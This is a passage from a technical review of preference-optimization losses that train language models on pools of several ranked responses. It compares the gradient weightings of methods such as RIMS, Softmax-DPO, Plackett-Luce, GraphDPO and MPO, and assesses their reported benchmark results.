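| All six pairs, merged | 5.77 | 7.8 |
| Listwise | 5.87 | 5.4 |

The usual all-pairs loss, with six separate comparisons, did worse than a single pair on both tests. The best version used all four responses but treated only the top one as preferred. Xie and colleagues conclude that it helps to consider every response, that one preferred response is enough, and that merging the rejected responses works better than treating them separately. They say the pointwise results were weak because even poor responses have positive target scores. Training made all four responses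 more likely and narrowed the gap between the best and the rest.

The evidence for merging is weaker than the table suggests. When the four values of p are close together, every sigmoid weight is near 0.5, and the separate and merged versions of best-against-each have almost the same gradient:

½ · (3∇p_best − ∇p₂ − ∇p₃ − ∇p₄)

Xie and colleagues describe the training curves of the two versions as broadly similar, but one wins 21.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and the other wins 5.1%. The two all-pairs versions also start with nearly the same gradient, yet their win rates are 14.6% and 7.8%. Such large differences between such similar losses suggest that something else, such as unstable training or the choice of learning rate, had a strong effect. The MT-Bench scores are closer together, but that test has only 80 tasks. The poor result for all pairs is therefore only a reason for caution.

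### Near-ties

In the image experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on only the widest-gap pair beat training on all six pairs from a pool of four, which also seems to contradict the Olmo results. The results may differ because the image pool kept its near-ties, while splitting the text pools into two groups removed most of theirs.

In Chen and colleagues' illustration, one image scores far above three similar ones, so three of the six pairs are near-ties whose order may be little more than noise. These near-ties have half the total weight at the start of training. DPO's sigmoid then increases their share, so the same mechanism that directs training towards C–D in the text example can direct it towards noise here. If the model learns to prefer the first image to each of the others by a margin of 2 but can't separate the other three, the clear pairs fall to a weight of 0.12 each, while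 the near-ties stay at 0.5 each and together have 81% of the total.

Chen and colleagues also derive a form of the all-pairs loss that takes less computation, but it doesn't solve this problem. It drops the log-sigmoid and keeps only the differences between scores, which leaves one fixed coefficient per image: 3, 1, −1 and −3 for a pool of four, from best to worst. The gradients of the two forms point in the same direction only while all the margins are equal, as at the start of training, although Chen and colleagues call the forms equivalent. Later in training, the simpler form still gives every pair the same weight, so the near-ties' share stays at 50% instead of rising to 81%. Their final method bases the coefficients on the reward scores, so the three similar images get similar coefficients.

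Cross pairs contain far fewer near-ties. If reward scores follow a normal distribution and the pool is large, about 14% of all possible pairs differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with about 2% of cross pairs between the top and bottom halves. Leng and colleagues also drew their responses from sixteen models of very different sizes, which probably widened the gaps in reward further.

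The protection depends on where the pool is split. Separating the first image from the other three would give three clear pairs and no near-ties. Splitting the pool into a top two and a bottom two would pair the second image with the third and fourth, so two of the four pairs would still be near-ties. Leng and colleagues dropped a prompt only if the scores of its two groups overlapped at the boundary, so their data could also contain some close pairs.

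The results from MPPO fit this explanation, since its all-pairs loss also compared every response with every other and did worse than a single pair. But the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, the image pool held four samples from one model, and Chen and colleagues' loss had no NLL term. A direct test would be to train one model on the 64 cross pairs from a pool of sixteen and another on all 120 pairs from the same pool, with everything else unchanged. None of these studies included that comparison.

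## Merging all candidates into one smooth pair

An all-pairs loss compares every preferred response with every rejected one and then averages the results. RIMS, which Tian and colleagues published in July 2026, first merges the preferred responses into one artificial score and the rejected responses into another, then compares the two.

Like RoseRAG, RIMS is for small models that answer questions from retrieved passages. It amounts to a smooth version of RoseRAG's hardest-pair rule. The least likely preferred response and the most likely rejected one get the most weight, but every other candidate gets some. The weights depend on the current model's likelihoods at each step, so they can change during training.

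### From a pool to a pseudo-pair

RIMS collects data in nearly the same way as RoseRAG, with five retrieved passages per question. The preferred responses are explanations that led the model to the correct answer, and the rejected ones are its ordinary answers. Repeated sampling gives n responses of each kind, and Tian and colleagues call n the smoothing size.

The merging step uses the log-sum-exp function:

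LSE_τ(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/τ) · log Σᵢ exp(τxᵢ)

The exponential makes large values dominate the sum, so the result is close to the largest x when the sharpness τ is high. It is at least the largest x and exceeds it by at most (log n)/τ. Its derivative with respect to xᵢ is exp(τxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τxⱼ), and these derivatives are positive weights that add up to 1.

For the rejected group, the hardest response is the one with the maximum log-likelihood, so RIMS applies the function directly. For the preferred group it is the one with the minimum, so RIMS reverses the signs before and after:

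log P_rejected = LSE_τ(log π_θ(y_l¹|x), …, log π_θ(y_lⁿ|x))

log P_preferred = −LSE_τ(−log π_θ(y_w¹|x), …, −log π_θ(y_wⁿ|x))

These two values form the pseudo-pair, and neither is the probability of any actual text. At τ = 1, P_rejected is the sum of the rejected responses' probabilities, so probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 merge into 0.03. Two preferred responses with those probabilities merge into 1/(1/0.02 + 1/0.01), or about 0.007, which is lower than either.

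Tian and colleagues replace the ordinary pair with the pseudo-pair in DPO, ORPO, and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), which drops DPO's reference model and adds an NLL term. CPO needs only the difference log P_preferred − log P_rejected, and ORPO converts the two probabilities into odds. DPO also needs the pseudo-responses' probabilities under the reference model, but the paper gives no formula for them. The natural choice is to merge the reference model's log-likelihoods in the same way.

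RIMS merges likelihoods instead of implicit scores, so its weights are already unequal at the first training step. It also shares RoseRAG's bias towards long preferred responses and short rejected ones.

### A soft minimum over every pair

Merging each group separately seems to avoid pairs altogether, but the result depends on the margin of every cross pair. This is easiest to see with the implicit scores s in place of the log-likelihoods. If i runs over the preferred responses and j over the rejected ones, the margin of the pseudo-pair is

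m_soft = −(1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(−τsᵢ) − (1/τ) log Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

The two logarithms combine into the logarithm of a product, and multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair:

m_soft = −(1/τ) log Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−τ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Each sᵢ − sⱼ is the policy margin of one cross pair. The pseudo-margin is therefore a soft minimum over all P × N margins, and it falls below the smallest of them by at most log(PN)/τ.

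With τ = 1 and no further scaling, the DPO loss −log σ(m_soft) becomes

L_merged = log(1 + Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−mᵢⱼ))

Computing a separate loss for each pair and adding them up gives

L_summed = Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−mᵢⱼ))

The second expression is the logarithm of a product. Expanding the product gives every term inside the first logarithm plus other positive terms, so the summed loss is larger whenever there is more than one pair. In the six-response example, the merged loss is 2.10 and the summed loss is 4.72.

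The gradients also differ. A pair's weight in the summed loss depends only on its own margin, while in the merged loss it is exp(−mᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(−m)), where the sum covers all pairs. When one pair's margin falls, its weight therefore rises and the other pairs' weights fall. C–D, the hardest pair, receives 34% of the total weight, compared with 21% under the all-pairs loss. The next table shows how each loss divides its gradient among the three responses in a group.

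| Response | Margin loss | All-pairs loss | Merged loss, τ = 1 | Hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 33% | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| B (preferred) | 33% | 33% | 29% | 0% |
| C (preferred) | 33% | 47% | 58% | 100% |
| D (rejected) | 33% | 48% | 59% | 100% |
| E (rejected) | 33% | 34% | 29% | 0% |
| F (rejected) | 33% | 19% | 12% | 0% |

Because of this competition, one extreme response can dominate the update. If C's implicit score fell from −0.5 to −2.5, the weight of B–D in the merged loss would drop from 0.15 to 0.04, although neither B nor D had changed. Its weight in the summed loss would stay at 0.55. C's dominance in the merged loss is a disadvantage if C is in the preferred group by mistake.

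The merged loss is older than its use in language models. Li, Song and Luo (2017), in *Improving Pairwise Ranking for Multi-label Image Classification*, used log(1 + Σ exp(−margin)) to make every correct label for an image score higher than every wrong one. They sampled at most 1,000 pairs per image because the number of pairs grows quickly. The factorisation makes sampling unnecessary. Ten correct labels and 990 wrong ones form 9,900 pairs, but the exact loss needs only 1,000 exponentials.

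*Circle Loss* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives this factorised form for face recognition and image retrieval, and shows that it becomes the triplet loss with hard mining as the sharpness goes to infinity. RIMS applies the same structure to the likelihoods of whole responses and adds a rule for choosing τ.

### Sums, means and small values of τ

Tian and colleagues state that log-sum-exp reduces to a uniform average as τ approaches zero. This is true of the weights but not of the value. When τ is small, exp(τx) is close to 1 + τx, which gives

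LSE_τ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (log n)/τ + mean(x)

The first term grows without limit as τ shrinks. The pseudo-margin subtracts one such term for each of the two groups, so it goes to minus infinity.

Dividing the sum by n before taking the logarithm removes the extra term. Asadi and Littman (2016) studied this version and called it mellowmax in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that mellowmax approaches the mean as the sharpness goes to zero and the maximum as the sharpness goes to infinity. The table shows both versions for the six-response example.

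| τ | Pseudo-margin with sums | Pseudo-margin with means | C–D's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | −∞ | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.1 | −21.41 | 0.56 | 13% |
| 1 | −1.97 | 0.23 | 34% |
| 5 | −0.91 | −0.47 | 94% |
| Approaching ∞ | −0.90 | −0.90 | 100% |

At τ = 1, the pseudo-margin with sums is −1.97, well below the hardest pair's margin of −0.9. With means, it is 0.23, between the hardest pair's margin and the average margin of 0.6.

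For a given τ, the versions with sums and means divide the weight among the pairs in the same proportions, but their total weights differ because the pseudo-margin goes through the sigmoid. At τ = 1, the total is 0.88 with sums and 0.44 with means. At τ = 0.1, the total with sums is almost exactly 1, and it would stay there even if the model learned to rank all the responses correctly. A single pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, but if all nine pairs had that margin, the merged loss with sums would still have a total weight of 0.55 at τ = 1.

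The problem mainly affects CPO and ORPO, which have no reference model. In DPO, if the reference model's likelihoods go through the same formula with the same τ, the extra terms cancel and training starts from a pseudo-margin of zero.

The version with means is also closely related to the all-pairs loss. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies replacing an average of losses with (1/t) · log mean(exp(t · loss)). This expression approaches the plain average as t approaches zero and the largest loss as t goes to infinity. For a DPO pair, exp(loss) = 1 + exp(−m), so setting t = 1 gives log(1 + mean exp(−m)), which is the merged loss with means at τ = 1. In the example, this loss is 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the all-pairs loss and 1.24 for the hardest pair alone.

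### Choosing the sharpness

A fixed τ is awkward because log-likelihoods can differ by a fraction of a unit in one pool and by dozens in another. In RIMS, the developer instead sets M, the most that log-sum-exp may exceed the true maximum, and a formula gives a τ that keeps the excess within M.

Let δ be the gap between the largest value and the second largest. Every value except the largest is at least δ below it, so the excess ε satisfies

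ε ≤ (1/τ) · log(1 + (n − 1)e^(−τδ)) ≤ ((n − 1)/τ) · e^(−τδ)

The second step uses log(1 + u) ≤ u. To keep ε below M, it is enough that

τδ · e^(τδ) ≥ δ(n − 1)/M

If a denotes the right-hand side, the smallest τ that meets this condition is W(a)/δ, where W is the Lambert W function and W(a) is the solution w of w·e^w = a.

The second-hardest candidate's weight relative to the hardest is e^(−τδ) = e^(−W(a)) = W(a)/a. In the six-response example, δ is 0.7 in both groups. With M = 1, the formula gives a = 1.4 and τ ≈ 1.0, so the second-hardest response in each group gets about half the weight of the hardest. The actual excess is about 0.54, which is below the limit.

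The next table gives results for four responses per group and M = 1. The last column shows the lowest share of its group's weight that the hardest candidate can have, which occurs when the other three are tied.

| Gap δ | τ | Runner-up's weight relative to the hardest | Hardest candidate's minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.37 | 0.79 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 80% |
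| 50 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 93% |

The formula lowers τ when the candidates are far apart, which keeps the other candidates' weights from vanishing. At τ = 1 and a gap of 50, the runner-up's relative weight would be e^(−50). Even with the lower τ, the hardest candidate gets nearly all the weight. An explanation of up to four sentences may contain a hundred tokens, so gaps of ten or more seem plausible, and in such pools RIMS would behave much like hard selection.

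For closely matched candidates, the formula makes τ higher than necessary. The excess is never more than (log n)/τ, so τ = (log n)/M is always enough to keep it within the limit. For n = 4 and M = 1, that is τ = 1.39, but the formula gives a larger τ whenever the gap is less than about 0.56, approaching 3 as the gap closes.

The preferred and rejected groups will usually have different gaps. Setting τ separately for each group would then no longer give an exact soft minimum over pairs, because the factorisation holds only when both sums use the same τ.

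### The variance theorem

Tian and colleagues also state a theorem that merging gives a less noisy gradient than hard selection. They analyse CPO on a fixed prompt and treat the pool of candidates as random. They measure each method's noise by its variance, which is the average squared distance between the gradient from one pool and the mean gradient over all pools.

The proof starts with a lower bound on the variance of hard selection. Number the candidates in each group from 1 to n, and consider two different pairs of positions, such as (1, 1) and (2, 3). Suppose the hardest pair is at each of them with probability at least p, and the average gradients in these two cases differ by at least d. The variance is then at least p²d².

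The proof next derives an upper bound U on the variance of the merged gradient. U contains twice the variance of the gradient with equal weights, plus a term that depends on how unequal the soft weights can become. The theorem's third assumption is that p²d² is greater than U. Since hard selection's variance is at least p²d² and the merged gradient's is at most U, this assumption nearly states the conclusion that the merged gradient has lower variance.

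The assumption also can't hold for the data that RIMS collects. The candidates in each group come from repeated runs of the same procedure, so their numbers only record the order in which the model generated them. Swapping the first and second candidates doesn't change the probability of the pool or the gradient from its hardest pair. The average gradient must therefore be the same wherever the hardest pair is, which makes d zero. The lower bound is then also zero, so it can't exceed U. The assumption could hold if the positions had some meaning, for example if the first response always came from one model and the second from another.

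Without the assumption, merging can increase the variance. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the rejected group contains four samples. The more common answer appears at least once in 97% of such groups, and hard selection then picks it. If the common answer contributes a gradient of 1 and the other a gradient of 0, and everything else stays fixed, the variance is 0.025 with hard selection, 0.052 with merging at τ = 1 and 0.060 with a plain average. But when gradients are unrelated to likelihoods, averaging four independent responses cuts the variance to a quarter of that from picking one.

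The upper bound has a smaller error. It limits the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the soft weights and equal weights. For four candidates with weights in the ratio 2:2:1:1, the stated bound is 0.15, but the true distance is 0.167. A looser bound would fix this.

The theorem compares how much each gradient varies around its own mean. This does not establish the abstract's claim that merging provably brings the gradient closer to that of an "oracle objective" when reward estimates are noisy. The theorem defines neither an oracle nor a noisy reward, and a gradient that varies little can still point in the wrong direction.

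### Results on four question sets

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of questions that each require several facts: HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the RoseRAG experiments also used, and MuSiQue and MultiHop-RAG. Training used the first 10,000 training questions from each set except MultiHop-RAG, where it used all the questions not set aside for testing. Each test had 500 questions, and the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

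| Question set | Qwen, RoseRAG | Qwen, RIMS | Gemma, RoseRAG | Gemma, RIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.6 | 39.0 | 41.4 | 42.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.6 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 35.8 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 45.4 | 52.6 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| MuSiQue | 9.4 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

RIMS scored 0 to 7.2 points higher than RoseRAG, with an average gain of 2.4. It did not beat ReAct, a prompting method that alternates between reasoning and searching, on MuSiQue with Gemma, where ReAct scored 13.0. This is the one exception to Tian and colleagues' description of RIMS as consistently better than all the earlier methods.

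Most of the individual gains are within sampling error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that when both models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. For 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, this is 2.2 points. The gain of 7.2 points is about three standard errors, and the others are all less than two.

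The eight results are more convincing together than individually. If they were independent, their average of 2.4 would have a standard error of about 0.7. Without the largest gain, the average would be 1.7 with a similar standard error. This calculation ignores variation between training runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors, which would allow a more exact test, but the RIMS paper reports neither.

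The comparison also depends on how the RIMS team reran the older methods. RoseRAG with Gemma scored 32.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the rerun, below RIMS's 35.8%, but Liu and colleagues had reported 37.2%. InstructRAG with Qwen scored 31.2% on HotPotQA in the RoseRAG paper and only 15.2% in the RIMS paper. These differences are larger than most of the gains in the table. They probably come from prompts and training details, since both papers used the same retriever, 2017 Wikipedia abstracts and first 500 development questions.

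Part of the 7.2-point gain could also come from switching to DPO, if Tian and colleagues kept ORPO when they reran RoseRAG. They don't say which loss they used, but RoseRAG originally used ORPO for most of its experiments. With RIMS on Qwen, DPO did better than CPO and ORPO, most clearly on MultiHop-RAG. Standard DPO has no NLL term, so its success suggests that emphasising hard candidates can work without one, which the RoseRAG experiments had left open.

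MultiHop-RAG, where the largest gain occurred, is a poor test of how well a model uses retrieved evidence in this setup. GPT-4 wrote its questions from 609 news articles published between September and December 2023 (Tang and Yang, 2024), but RIMS searched a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, which can't contain that news. About 56% of the questions ask for a comparison or an order of events, with answers such as "yes", "no" or "before". Another 12% have no answer in the articles, so the expected response is "insufficient information" or similar.

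A model can therefore improve by learning which short answers are expected and how often each is right. Qwen scored only 7.4% before RoseRAG's preference training and 45.4% after it, so this kind of learning probably explains much of the rise. Tian and colleagues also split the questions into training and test sets at random. A test question can draw on the same article as a training question and have the same answer, so memorising names helps too.

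Tian and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved passages on HotPotQA. The untrained model did worse with more than five passages, while RIMS stayed at a similar level. RoseRAG also held up with extra passages in its own experiments, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of merging.

### How much the merging formula adds

In the most useful comparison, Tian and colleagues kept the pseudo-pair but combined the candidates with two simpler formulas, which they tested on MultiHop-RAG with Qwen. "Average" takes the mean log-likelihood of a group, much like the Margin loss without its length correction. "Weighted" uses fixed weights proportional to each response's probability under the untrained model.

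| Preferred group | Rejected group | 3 responses per group | 4 responses per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 48.0 | 50.6 |
| Average | Weighted | 47.0 | 43.4 |
| Weighted | Average | 45.2 | 48.8 |
| Weighted | Weighted | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | 50.8 | 52.4 |

RoseRAG scored 45.4 on the same questions, 7.0 points below RIMS. Plain averaging with four responses per group scores 50.6, which accounts for 5.2 points of that gap. Log-sum-exp adds the other 1.8 points, less than one standard error. With three responses per group, log-sum-exp leads averaging by 2.8 points, well under two standard errors. Most of the improvement on these questions therefore seems to come from using several responses, or from other differences between RoseRAG and RIMS, and the benefit of emphasising the hard responses is uncertain.

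The weighted versions also cast some doubt on that emphasis. On the rejected side, they favor the responses that are most likely under the untrained model, the same ones the hardest-pair rule would pick. Because the probabilities of whole responses can differ by many orders of magnitude, one response may receive almost all the weight. Combining these weights with an averaged preferred group gave 47.0 and 43.4, both below plain averaging. On the preferred side, weighting by probability favors the easiest responses instead of the hardest. No version uses fixed weights that favor unlikely preferred responses, so the ablation doesn't show whether updating the weights during training helps.

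A test on HotPotQA partly shows whether RIMS benefits more from including the other candidates or from repeating the selection. With a small M, log-sum-exp is close to hard selection, but RIMS still chooses the hardest pair again at every step, unlike RoseRAG. Its accuracy at that setting was about the same as RoseRAG's. Accuracy peaked at M = 1, so including the other candidates seems to have helped more. However, Tian and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing M or n. If they tuned these values on the test questions, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

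In another HotPotQA test, which repeated each setting four times, larger pools lowered accuracy even though the method is meant to make use of more responses. Tian and colleagues suggest that larger pools dilute the influence of the hardest candidates even when M stays fixed. The formula for τ allows this. With a gap of 1 and M = 1, the hardest candidate's minimum share falls from 64% with two responses to 49% with four and 40% with eight. Accuracy may not fall on every dataset, since RIMS scored slightly higher with four responses than with three on MultiHop-RAG.

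Correct answers mislabeled as rejected could also explain the decline. Tian and colleagues check the preferred responses against the correct answer but describe no such check for the rejected ones. On the HotPotQA test questions, ordinary answers from untrained Qwen and Gemma were right 29.0% and 39.2% of the time, respectively. If the training questions are similar, many rejected responses contain the correct answer, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one. Removing those responses and repeating the test would show whether pool size is the problem.

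The check on preferred responses is also limited, because it covers only the final answer. In the paper's one worked example, the question describes a technology company in the news, and the correct answer is Google. The model trained with RoseRAG answers Vox Media, while the one trained with RIMS answers Google. However, the RIMS model's explanation includes the false claim that Google owns The Verge, The Age and TechCrunch through Vox Media, though Tian and colleagues present the example as evidence of better reasoning. A response like this would pass the filter and join the preferred group.

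## Losses over rankings and sets of responses

RIMS merges the preferred responses into one group and the rejected responses into another, then compares the two groups. Other losses merge only the rejected responses, model the pool as a ranking, or raise the preferred group's share of the total. All these losses use the exponentials of the responses' scores, but they distribute the gradient very differently.

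### One preferred response against all the rejected ones

Softmax-DPO trains the model to pick a preferred response out of a set that also contains every rejected one. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, developed it for recommending films, books and music, where the user chose one item and the other candidates count as rejected. If i is the preferred response and j runs over the rejected ones, the loss is

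L_softmax = −log [exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))] = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

With one rejected response, this is the ordinary DPO loss. *STAIF* (2026) uses the same choice model for following complex instructions, and *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for multimodal models.

If p is the fraction inside the first logarithm, the gradient pushes the preferred response up with weight 1 − p and pushes the rejected responses down with the same total weight, split in proportion to exp(sⱼ). In the six-response example, p is 0.52 for A, so its weight is 0.48. D receives 59% of the downward push, E 29% and F 12%, as in RIMS at τ = 1. A developer with several preferred responses can average the loss over them. B's weight is then 0.67 and C's is 0.81.

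The weight also depends on the number of rejected responses, N. When all scores are zero, the weight is N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 with one rejected response and 0.94 with fifteen.

Chen and colleagues compared the joint loss with ordinary DPO trained on the same three rejected items, split into separate pairs. The table shows how often the model's first choice was the item the user chose.

| Training | LastFM (%) | MovieLens (%) | Goodreads (%) |
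|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected item | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, three rejected items in separate pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Softmax-DPO, three rejected items | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

Comparing the last two rows separates the effect of the loss from that of the extra data. Their scores differ by less than one point on two of the datasets and by 3.2 points on MovieLens. The MovieLens scores in the table are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests a test set of 95 users, so the 3.2-point gap would correspond to three users.

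### A ranking as a series of choices

In an appendix to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss for whole rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, which picks responses one at a time from the top. If the responses are numbered from best to worst,

L_PL = Σₖ −log [exp(sₖ) / Σ_{i≥k} exp(sᵢ)]

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. The unknown constant Z(x) cancels at every step, just as it does for a pair. Each step is a Softmax-DPO loss that sets one response against everything ranked below it.

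The judge's ranking from A to F gives five steps. D loses to A, B and C in the first three steps and beats E and F in the fourth, so the loss pushes it both down and up. The net pushes are similar in size. A, B and C go up by 0.62, 0.55 and 0.58, and D, E and F go down by 0.62, 0.51 and 0.62. Before training, when all scores are zero, the pushes differ more in size. F, the worst response, goes down by 1.45, while A, the best, goes up by only 0.83 and D goes up very slightly.

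Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, used this series of choices in a method called PRO. They replaced the implicit score with the average log-probability per token, which needs no reference model, and added an NLL term on the best response. They trained LLaMA-7B on dialogues with two ranked responses each, then added a third response from another model. A separate reward model scored the results:

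| Third response | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 52.3 | 55.4 |
| From Alpaca | 59.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| From ChatGPT | 64.1 | 63.1 | 68.0 |

With two responses, the ranking has only one step, so PRO's lead over DPO in the first row must come from its other features, such as the NLL term. With three responses, PRO trails DPO slightly in one case and leads by 3.9 points in the other. Adding ChatGPT's responses raised PRO's score by 12.6 points, so the source of the data mattered more than the choice of loss.

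Song and colleagues also propose multiplying each lower-ranked response's score by its reward gap from the higher-ranked response it is compared with, to penalize near-ties less. But the penalty grows with the gap only while the gaps are small, and with larger gaps the formula can penalize a near-tie more than a much worse response. Suppose three responses have rewards of 9, 8 and 1 and the same average log-probability, −1. The formula multiplies the best response's score by the largest gap, so the three scores become −8, −1 and −8. At the first step, the near-tied response then gets a downward push of about 1.0, while the worst response gets only 0.007.

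### When a complete ranking does harm

A ranking loss needs an order, but many scoring methods don't supply one. If a program marks five of eight mathematics answers correct, 15 of the 28 pairs contain a real preference and 13 are ties. Ordering the answers arbitrarily within the correct and incorrect groups turns the ties into false comparisons.

The order in which answers are listed has a large effect under the Plackett-Luce loss. At the start of training, the correct answer listed first gets an upward push of 0.88, while the one listed fifth gets 0.12. Among the incorrect answers, the downward push ranges from 0.22 to 1.72.

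If the pipeline breaks ties at random, these differences average out over many prompts at first, leaving only noise. Once the scores diverge, random ordering also has a systematic effect. Each response in a tied pair is equally likely to be ranked first, so the expected loss for that pair is lowest when the two implicit scores are equal. Training therefore moves the scores of tied responses closer together, although nothing in the data justifies this. A rule that breaks ties by length or some other feature would teach the model to favour that feature.

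Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, work out the exact Plackett-Luce probability that every preferred response ranks above every rejected one, whatever the order within each group. With k preferred responses, the formula adds up k! possible orders, or 2ᵏ terms in a more compact form. They consider this too expensive and minimise a simpler upper bound on the loss:

L_bound = −Σ_{preferred} sᵢ + k · log Σ_{all} exp(s)

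For eight preferred responses, the exact formula has only 256 terms, and computing them takes far less computation than running a language model on each response. The alternating signs in the compact form may require careful arithmetic.

The bound also changes training by pushing a preferred response down if its share of the exponentials over the whole pool exceeds 1/k. In the example, A's share is 38%, above one third, so the bound lowers A. The exact loss never lowers a preferred response, because strengthening one can only make the preferred group more likely to take the top places. The exact loss splits its upward push among A (17%), B (35%) and C (48%).

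In recommendation tests with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and three datasets, the bound gave higher scores than a sum of separate pair losses in all six comparisons. The measure was NDCG@5, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of a list of five and has a maximum of 1. On recommendation requests from Reddit, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.137 with the bound, 0.115 with summed pairs and 0.104 with Softmax-DPO. The smallest gains over summed pairs, about 0.003, are within the sampling error. Softmax-DPO used only one preferred item at a time, so its lower scores partly reflect less data.

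Ranking responses helps when the ranking reflects real differences between them. For MovieLens, Zhu and colleagues replaced the two groups with four levels based on users' ratings, and the smaller model's score rose from 0.065 to 0.073.

### GraphDPO: comparisons only across levels

GraphDPO keeps the levels that the scores support and leaves ties alone. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, put responses with equal scores in the same layer, then compare each response with everything in strictly lower layers:

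ℓᵢ = log(1 + Σ_{j below i} exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The loss for a prompt is the average of ℓᵢ over the responses that beat at least one other response. The name comes from drawing an arrow from each response to every response it beats. Tied responses have no arrow between them, so neither affects the other's gradient directly.

In one of their examples, two programs pass all the tests, three pass 60% and three pass none. This gives 21 comparisons, leaving out seven ties. At the start of training, the programs that pass 60% become more likely overall, because each beats three others and loses to only two.

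Computing the loss can take time proportional to the pool size K, because every response in a layer is compared with the same lower layers. One pass adds up the exponentials in each layer, a second accumulates these sums from the bottom, and a third uses them to compute each ℓᵢ. If the arrows don't form layers, the time can grow with K². Liu and colleagues used the slower loop in their experiments, since its running time is negligible for eight responses.

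If every response has a different score, GraphDPO becomes the Plackett-Luce loss, apart from the averaging. A developer whose reward model gives decimal scores must therefore decide how close two scores have to be to count as a tie. With only two layers, GraphDPO is Softmax-DPO averaged over the preferred responses. The formula for each preferred response is identical, although Liu and colleagues describe GraphDPO as similar to such losses but different in its weighting.

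They also argue that the loss reduces the effect of noise, because a rejected response with a low implicit score gets little weight. But like the hardest-pair rule, the loss can put the most weight on a good response that the checker wrongly rejected.

### Raising the preferred group's share

Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) treats the preferred group as a unit. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, minimise

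L_MPO = −log P, where P = Σ_{preferred} exp(sᵢ) / Σ_{all} exp(s)

P is the chance of drawing a preferred response if each response's chance is proportional to exp(s). (MPO is unrelated to MPPO, despite the similar name.)

To find the weights, write −log P as the logarithm of the total sum minus the logarithm of the preferred sum. For a preferred response, the derivative with respect to its score is

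exp(sᵢ)/Σ_{all} exp(s) − exp(sᵢ)/Σ_{preferred} exp(s) = −(1 − P) · exp(sᵢ)/Σ_{preferred} exp(s)

MPO uses a soft maximum of the preferred scores. The total upward push is 1 − P, and each preferred response gets a share proportional to exp(sᵢ), so those with higher scores get more. In the example, P is 0.64, and A gets 60% of the push, B 27% and C 13%. RIMS uses a soft minimum, which gives more to preferred responses with lower scores, because the shares are proportional to exp(−sᵢ) at τ = 1.

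The table shows how each loss divides its upward push among A, B and C, and its downward push among D, E and F.

| Response | Softmax-DPO, averaged | Plackett-Luce, full ranking | MPO | MPO with deviation weights | Smooth pseudo-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 35% | 60% | 76% | 13% |
| B | 34% | 31% | 27% | 21% | 29% |
| C | 41% | 33% | 13% | 4% | 58% |
| D | 59% | 35% | 59% | 37% | 59% |
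| E | 29% | 29% | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| F | 12% | 35% | 12% | 33% | 12% |

One preferred response with a high enough implicit score nearly eliminates MPO's push. If A's score rose to 7 and nothing else changed, the total push would fall from 0.36 to 0.002, although the model would still rank C below D. Under averaged Softmax-DPO, C would keep its weight of 0.81. MPO's behaviour helps if C is in the preferred group by mistake, but hurts if C is a good answer that the model has yet to learn.

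The weighted form, also known as SWEPO, emphasises responses with unusual reward scores. It splits the pool at the mean reward and replaces each score with

s(y) + α · |reward(y) − mean reward|

The mean in the example is 5.17, so the groups stay the same. The table uses α = 0.5, which shifts weight towards A among the preferred responses and towards F among the rejected. As α grows, almost all the weight goes to A and F, so the method approaches best-versus-worst selection.

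The paper's main text and published code use the absolute deviation for this term, but one appendix uses the signed deviation, which lowers the scores of responses below the mean. With the signed deviation, F would get 3% of the downward push instead of 33%.

### Separating the loss from the extra data

Liu and colleagues compared most of these losses in one set of experiments. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models online with eight responses per prompt and tested them on grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and programming (APPS). LiPO, one of the other methods, weights pairs by their effect on a ranking measure.

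| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | APPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best-versus-worst pair | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
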